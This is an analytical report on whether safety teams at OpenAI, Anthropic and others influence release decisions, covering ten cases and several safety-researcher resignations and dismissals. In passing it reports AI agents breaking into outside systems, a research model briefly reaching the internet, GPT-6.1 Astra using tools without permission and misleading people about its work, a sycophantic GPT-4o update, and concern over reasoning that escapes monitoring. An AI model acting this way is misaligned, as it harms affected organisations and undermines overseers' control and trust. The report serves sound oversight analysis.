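The interview studies agree closely, but they are less independent than they look. The researchers found participants through referrals, personal networks and LinkedIn in a small field, so some may have interviewed the same people. Ali's and Ahlawat's teams both started from theories of decoupling, which made it easier for them to notice examples of it. The samples are also small. The 106 interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues averaged 27 participants.

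Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive companies are probably under-represented. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, but those who feared for their jobs may have stayed away, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear. Widder and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from their volunteers how common any concern is. The interviews are much better evidence that a mechanism exists than that it is typical.

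No comparable study of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to have been published. These staff should be better placed than the earlier ethics teams. One of Ahlawat's interviewees recalled that their team had no product and had to find some to work on, whereas safeguards staff at a frontier developer build part of the product. Frontier safety teams also have a written role in the launch procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for its rules on who decides whether to release a model and on what basis. Such rules should make late involvement less of a problem, at least for the most capable models.

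Safety staff still have to persuade someone else at the final step. When Rakova's team presented early results at a workshop, several groups of participants recommended that people at many levels, from employees to board members, be able to veto an AI system without anyone overruling them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar demand of frontier developers, and distinguishes the power to stop a system from the power to recommend stopping it. Its model is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the countdown. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so the older studies' findings on personal standing, metrics and legal pressure probably apply to its advice too.

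A better way to study frontier developers would be to ask each safety researcher for their last ten recommendations, successful or not, and then ask the managers who received them what they had planned beforehand. Non-disclosure agreements would make this hard for a university team, but the outside organisations that OpenAI has agreed to admit could try it much more easily.

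## Decisions in which safety advice was followed or overruled

No outsider has yet reviewed a frontier developer's last ten safety recommendations. The nearest substitute is ten decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2026 that became public because an employee talked to a reporter or the company explained itself. For each decision, we can ask what the safety staff advised, who decided, what the company stood to lose by being cautious, where the account comes from, and what else could explain the outcome.

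Companies often don't disclose what their safety teams advised. A company that holds back a model usually announces that it had safety concerns, but doesn't say whether its safety team asked for the hold, accepted it or wanted a longer one.

### A review that Microsoft skipped

OpenAI and Microsoft, its multibillion-dollar investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a description of its safety policies, Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them.

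In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times, in a 2024 report republished by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

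Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later reporting supports his claim that approval was missing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt in which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The New Yorker reached the same conclusion after more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports the magazine's finding that OpenAI had advised against the test, and adds that Microsoft later confirmed the episode.

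Microsoft therefore seems to have gone ahead against OpenAI's advice and without the required review. Waiting would have delayed it in a race to put a chatbot into its search engine. The test in India produced a warning, since users there had apparently met the chatbot's hostile side months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, Fortune (2023) reported. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of the wider launch. Microsoft launched anyway, and Semafor noted that the company did not at first disclose the Indian test.

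All this is better evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI, because Microsoft ignored the advice of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's own conduct is in question mainly because of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, told his directors. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent director learned of the Indian test from an employee after Altman had attended a board meeting without mentioning it. Hagey's excerpt adds that Altman told the board the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later found it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly wrote that the company's lawyers saw no need for the committee to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, but OpenAI's chief lawyer contradicted him.

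The review procedures were new, and people at Microsoft may not have thought of a limited trial as a release. That could excuse the test in India, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's directors had to hear about it from an employee.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. The company's preparedness team had to complete the tests for severe risks in one week. A representative of the team anonymously told the Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal republished, that a week had been enough but the timing had been "squeezed". According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, the same person said that this was not the best way to do the work and that the team was rethinking its approach.

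OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before testing began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A company spokesman conceded that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI cut corners.

Nobody has reported that the GPT-4o testers asked for a postponement or found a danger that executives ignored, though critics often cite the launch as a case of overruled advice. OpenAI set the launch date first, and the testing had to fit before it. The party invitations are weak evidence that the safety team lacked influence, because staff could reasonably have expected the model to pass. GPT-4 had been public for more than a year, and its successor was not necessarily much more dangerous. The compressed week of testing is stronger evidence, because an influential team should at least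 be able to get enough time for its own tests, and a second week would have done OpenAI little harm.

The problem may have gone beyond one launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought the dangers of current models were exaggerated and valued safety mainly as marketing. Managers could also have believed that the danger would come from later models, so thorough testing could wait. If so, we should expect testing to become slower and more expensive as the models improve.

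### An update that felt wrong to its testers

The best-documented evidence that safety teams lack influence comes from OpenAI itself. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

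The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of ordinary users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious person could get the model to do direct harm, so a model that flattered ordinary people could pass. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

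Experienced model designers had also talked to the new version, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from its other checks and launched the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

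OpenAI was unusually frank in calling the launch "the wrong call", but it did not name the person who made the decision. Waiting would only have delayed a routine update, so caution had little downside. However, the testers had expressed a vague unease and, as far as we know, did not recommend stopping the launch.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the people who had talked to the model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic, because odd models are common during development and it is very hard to tell what is wrong with one. Which view is right depends on how often testers had felt uneasy about an update, which OpenAI hasn't published. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five, a manager could be forgiven for discounting their unease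 about the last, but if they had felt uneasy only about that one, ignoring them was a serious error.

OpenAI staff also emphasised different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which judged the release premature, quotes a model designer who blamed the standing instructions OpenAI gave the model at launch. It also quotes the head of model behaviour, who thought the company had used people's feedback with too little nuance. Neither explanation involves anyone overruling the safety staff. The testers' main job was to judge the model's general behaviour, so they only loosely fit this report's definition of a safety team. The case is better evidence that the formal safety tests were too narrow.

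OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception more to track general progress than to block releases. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

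Promises are easy to make after an embarrassment. OpenAI's promise would be meaningful if the company later gave up a capable, marketable model because of how the model behaved, and it had the chance to do so 17 months later.

### Erotic conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content tested whether its staff could influence a product that would probably have sold. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would permit erotica for verified adults. The Wall Street Journal later reported opposition from within the company and from its outside advisers on well-being. OpenAI postponed the feature more than once, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

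OpenAI did what the objectors wanted, but it also had other reasons to. It was struggling to tell adults from minors reliably, some investors disliked the idea, and it wanted to concentrate on its main products. Any of these reasons could have been enough on its own. We would learn more if we knew whether OpenAI was ever ready to launch and stopped only because of the objections.

### Models and training held back in 2026

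Supporters of safety teams can cite more recent cases. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, and two months earlier it had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards fell short. No written rule therefore forced the company to give up those sales. The decision depended on what testers found about the model's hacking ability, but outsiders don't know whether the testers recommended the restriction or executives thought of it themselves.

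OpenAI became more cautious that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, linked the pause to risks the company had found in its next model, Astra. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

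OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The Critical rating therefore changed the terms of the release and delayed it a little, but didn't prevent it. The British government's AI Security Institute found in simulations that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI stressed in its documentation that Astra still respected more limits than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

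Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By then, both companies had reported that test versions of their models had got into other organisations' online systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

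OpenAI paused work again in September, this time suspending the training, evaluation and internal use of its most powerful models after an internal research model exploited a faulty setting and briefly reached the internet. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports put it on 20 September. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, so the pause lasted less than a month if the earlier date is right, or less than two weeks if the later one is.

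### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but called off the release in late September.

The new model was supposed to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle, but in internal tests it sometimes persisted too far. During one task, it tried to use a tool or service without the proper permission. It was also more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had done, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for reporting its work to the user.

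Of the ten cases, the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra most resembles the finished product in the earlier worked example, which a company with a decorative safety team would rarely give up. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) both attribute the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards. Jain, the head of safety, gave the reasons herself, citing behavioural faults that only testing would have found before launch. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release. We still don't know whether Jain recommended the decision or explained one that Altman had made for other reasons.

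The decision probably cost OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. So customers still had a new flagship to buy. OpenAI could also use the shelved model's base for further training, so it didn't have to write off everything it had spent.

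In November, nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Ordinary subscribers can use both, although OpenAI rates them Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning it could speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests. Filters do little to stop an agent that exceeds its permissions during a harmless task, though monitoring might catch it.

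By December 2026, OpenAI had resumed the paused training without internet access, and a more capable successor had replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. The holds had changed how OpenAI trained its models and when it released them, but the company kept building more powerful ones and selling them to the public.

### What else could explain the restraint

A company that lacks the chips to serve a large model to millions of people could restrict access and cite safety without giving anything up. Such a shortage is a plausible partial explanation for the limited release of Mythos Preview, because a small group of selected organisations needs far less computing capacity than the public would.

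A chip shortage does not explain the limits on GPT-6 Astra well. A company short of chips would limit how many people used the model or how much they used it, but OpenAI opened it to paying users and refused one kind of request.

GPT-6.1 is harder to judge because OpenAI may have been happy to wait for a cheaper model. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.1's successor beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test called Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. But OpenAI could have dealt with high costs by raising the price or capping usage, without telling customers that its model gave misleading accounts of its own work.

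Liability is a stronger explanation, because OpenAI notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them might consider legal action. An agent that uses a service without permission could also create legal trouble for the customer running it. A company lawyer who read the GPT-6.1 test results would have had good reason to advise against the launch, whatever the safety team thought.

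The safety staff still had some influence, because someone had to run the tests before a lawyer could read the results. They may have relied on the lawyers' authority, as the ethics teams in the interview studies often did.

The effect of government pressure is just as hard to separate from that of the safety team's advice. S2P Mag lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents interacted improperly with the services of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI was still investigating an attempt on a Department of Education website. A company that has just had to explain this to the government has a strong reason to avoid releasing an agent that exceeds its authority. In 2024, by contrast, the White House only said that it expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on testing, and OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. The change since then fits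 the theory that outside pressure produces restraint, but it fits equally well with the models having become more dangerous.

Some people suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. The Decoder cites GPT-2, which OpenAI described in 2019 as too dangerous to release publicly. The announcement brought the company enormous attention, and a few months later two students matched the model's performance. The suspicion fits Mythos Preview fairly well, since a model that can break into well-defended software sounds impressive, and the organisations that received it were potential customers.

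GPT-6.1 doesn't fit that explanation well. Businesses buy agents to do work without supervision, so announcing that one misreports what it did is bad advertising. The announcement may still have impressed legislators and made the next release look more trustworthy.

The same fact could also mean that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 simply because it was defective, as any software company might do with an agent that ignores permissions. If so, the case supports the earlier prediction that safety staff have most power where a fault would hurt the company itself. It gives us much less reason to think OpenAI would give up a model that pleased its customers but endangered everyone else.

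### Before and after harm

We can learn more from a hold that comes before a public incident than from one that comes after. Before anything has gone wrong, executives usually know about a danger only because someone tested for it, so the safety staff must at least have supplied the information. After a public incident, executives can learn about the danger from the news, and almost any company would pause for a while, even one that had ignored its safety team for years.

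Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any reported harm from the model, and OpenAI shelved the erotic feature before launching it. The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o, both companies' training pauses in August and OpenAI's second pause in September all came after something had gone wrong.

The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra fall in between. OpenAI restricted one model and shelved the other before either had harmed customers, but only after other OpenAI agents had caused a series of public incidents. After those incidents, even a company that kept a safety team only for its reputation would have had a motive to hold the models back, so both decisions are weaker evidence of a real check than they would have been a year earlier.

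A safety team with real authority over a pause would be able to set the conditions for ending it, and neither company has shown that its safety team could do this. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after deciding for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI deserves some credit for launching a search for such weaknesses, but it restarted training before these results came out.

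### The cases together

The costs in the table are rough judgements, because neither company has published what its caution cost.

| Decision | What safety staff are known to have advised | Outcome | Cost of caution | Who says so | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 test in India, 2022** | OpenAI reportedly advised against it | Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval | Time in a race to launch a chatbot | Former staff and journalists; Microsoft at first denied it | Unclear rules about limited trials |
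| **GPT-4o tests, 2024** | No known request for a delay | OpenAI kept its launch date, and testers had one week | Perhaps a week or two | An anonymous tester and other insiders | Managers expected little danger from this model |
| **GPT-4o update, April 2025** | Some testers felt that its behaviour was off | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days | A short delay to a routine update | OpenAI | The warning was vague and the other results were good |
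| **Erotica in ChatGPT, 2025–26** | Some staff and outside advisers objected | OpenAI postponed and then shelved it | Sales of a popular feature | Journalists | Trouble checking ages, investors' doubts, other priorities |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026** | Not public | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | Sales to the general public | Anthropic | Scarce computing power, publicity |
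| **OpenAI's training pauses, August 2026** | Not public | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | Weeks of development | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| **Anthropic's training pause, August 2026** | Not public | Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks | Slower training in some areas | Anthropic | Its models' own break-ins |
| **GPT-6 Astra, September 2026** | Not public, but OpenAI rated it Critical | OpenAI released it without its full hacking abilities | Some specialist customers | OpenAI | Liability, government pressure |
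| **OpenAI's second pause, September 2026** | Not public | OpenAI resumed on 1 October without internet access | Days or weeks of development | OpenAI | Another escape, and incidents involving government sites |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | The head of safety gave the reasons, but her advice is not public | OpenAI shelved it and released a successor in November | Nearly two months without an upgrade | OpenAI and journalists | Liability, government pressure, a defective product |

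How often companies chose caution depends on how the decisions in the table are counted. In seven of the ten, the company ended up taking the cautious option, but four of those seven are OpenAI's responses to a single run of incidents in the summer of 2026. If we treat those four as one case, the count is four out of seven. It would change again if we left out the decisions where the safety staff's advice is unknown.

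Counting the cases more carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because each one became public for a reason connected with its outcome. People who were unhappy with the result disclosed the India case and the rushed tests, while companies that wanted credit disclosed most of the holds. The flattering update became public because millions of people could see that something was wrong with it. If testers had stopped it in time, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it. An update that testers disliked but users never complained about would also have stayed secret.

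We also don't know how many decisions there were. Even among the major updates to GPT-4o, outsiders know the testers' opinion of only one. The sample contains no decision by Google DeepMind, which could mean that its executives quietly follow the safety team's advice, that they quietly ignore it, or that fewer of its staff talk to reporters.

The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations should provide much of the data needed for a proper count of OpenAI's decisions. An outside reviewer with the full list could work out how often Leadership followed the expensive ones, but the list would omit any launch that, like the test in India, was never submitted for safety review.

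## Resignations, dismissals and public dissent

Safety staff know what they advised and how the company responded, so those who resign, are dismissed or speak out could fill some of the gaps in the public record. Their accounts are more informative when they are specific. A complaint that safety comes second is too vague to check, unlike a complaint that the chief executive refused a second week of tests.

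The best-known early dispute was over a research paper. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper overlooked relevant research. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Because the original dispute was about what researchers could publish, it is weak evidence about whether the team could stop a product launch.

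Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). His most concrete complaint was that OpenAI had devoted too little computing power to the problem, although it had promised the team 20% of its supply. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases for safety, though Leike had not named one that it should have delayed.

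### The resignations of 2026

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 with an essay in the New York Times. Scripps News reported that she objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and she thought advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody knows how to understand or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps' request for comment, but had previously said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue. Hitzig's objection was to how OpenAI makes money, and a safety team could have a veto over every model release without having any say in that.

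In the same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure principles really guided actions. The second statement could be a serious charge from someone in his job, but he didn't name a specific decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had rejected his advice.

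Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had alarmed him, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. His resignation is evidence of how frightened a well-informed person had become, but it provides little evidence about how Anthropic treated its safety team, because a competitor's models had prompted him to leave.

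The resignations at Google DeepMind concerned agreements that let the Pentagon use Google's models in classified work. Around 600 employees petitioned against classified military work in April. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, left in June. According to BBC reporting relayed by Financial Express, he later wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign such an agreement, and that Google then signed one. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October.

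Turner alleges that a contract contradicted an assurance executives gave staff about which customers Google would accept. His allegation is the easiest of these to check, because the contract can be compared with the assurance. If he is right, executives misled their staff or changed their minds. Kirsch came closer to alleging that Google had ignored a safety problem. He argued that current models are not robust enough for military use, and that Google can barely see how the military uses them after handing them over.

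Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts under a consistent process. It had said earlier that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This only partly answers Kirsch, who doubted that Google could detect violations of those restrictions.

Most of these people therefore objected to a line of business or to the whole industry. So did the former OpenAI employees who asked officials and a court in 2025 to stop the company from abandoning its non-profit roots, as Fortune reported. These objections may be correct, and a company should probably worry when its own researchers raise them. But a safety team can be a real check on how a company builds and releases its models without influencing who its customers or owners are, so these resignations are weak evidence on whether companies follow their safety teams' advice.

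### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

The most relevant allegation comes from two OpenAI employees who have not complained publicly under their own names. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described it in a letter to Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that the two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

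If this is accurate, it is a clear case of an overruled recommendation. The employees identified a specific gap, the executives had a commercial reason for leaving it open, and a model that OpenAI wasn't monitoring then escaped. This is stronger evidence than the rushed GPT-4o tests of 2024, because nobody has reported that the GPT-4o testers asked for more time.

The account reached the public third-hand, however, and leaves out what the two employees proposed and what it would have cost. We also don't know how many other warnings OpenAI's executives had received. If employees raised dozens of concerns and only this one came true, the executives' judgement looks better than this case alone suggests. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August.

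### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to people. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read these steps for signs of deception or sabotage. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning in this way. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

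According to The Wall Street Journal, the main source for the next few paragraphs, the subject became urgent in the summer of 2026. People at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

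By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and had worried internally that METR would get too little access. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

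On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

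The three report different reasons, which the table sets beside OpenAI's public comments.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tomek Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
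| **Mikita Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| **Jasmine Wang** | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak added that he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when, according to an NPR report republished by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to the recruiting inbox and that the IT department did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

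OpenAI defended the firings in a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" they had published. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes it as alleging a "pattern of misconduct".

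Both sides agree that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang had opened the email. They also agree that the researchers had argued for safety inside the company, which says it "championed their voices". They disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and whether any of them passed on confidential information, which all three deny. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him.

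### The letter and its effects

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers keep talking to the rest of the field. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a further request that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

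A research leader at OpenAI replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out that OpenAI would express support for them whether or not it meant it. The stated agreement was hardly a costly signal in the sense used earlier.

The researchers also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that "the norms inside OpenAI are shifting". Korbak later said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Their account is plausible, since the rules the three allegedly broke remain unclear to outsiders and perhaps to staff. But it comes from people in a dispute with the company, and no current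 employee has confirmed it publicly, though employees who were afraid to speak would be unlikely to do so.

They had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. That has not happened so far, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR. The agreements may still restrict what worried employees can do. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

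Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who told them in confidence about overruled advice would be taking a considerable risk.

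The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. By late November there had been no public report of a lawsuit or settlement.

### Whether OpenAI retaliated

The case has at least three possible explanations. The researchers may have committed a serious breach that OpenAI can't or won't describe, or OpenAI may have used a minor breach to get rid of critics. Balesni has suggested a third possibility, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

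Critics of OpenAI emphasise that each researcher was given a different reason. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought this made the reasons look like pretexts. Wang's case supports him most, because she was told she lost her job over access that OpenAI has said it did not mind. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, but it hasn't said so.

All three were prominent safety advocates, but this is less suspicious than it seems. The leak appeared to have gone through an outside safety researcher, so even honest investigators would have started with people who talked to such researchers, and those people tend to be safety advocates. OpenAI's refusal to give details is also weak evidence for either side, because employers usually keep quiet about dismissals whether or not they have behaved well.

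OpenAI's history makes retaliation somewhat more likely. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason it dismissed him instead of warning him. But this is also one side's account, and a company with valuable secrets will have some real leaks.

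Comparing how OpenAI treated critical and uncritical employees would be more informative than looking at the company's history. Security staff questioned other employees in the same inquiry, and Korbak says that disappearing messages are considered a basic precaution throughout Silicon Valley. If colleagues who had never criticised OpenAI used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company enforced its rules selectively, but if it dismissed such colleagues too, its denial becomes much more credible. A court or a congressional committee could ask for the records of how those employees were treated.

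Even a justified dismissal would leave OpenAI with fewer people to argue against opaque models. The company may soon have to choose between a more powerful design and one that people can monitor. That choice will be better evidence of its safety team's influence than the company's praise for the three researchers.

### Contracts that keep staff quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the wording, including a promise not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI "to any third party". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

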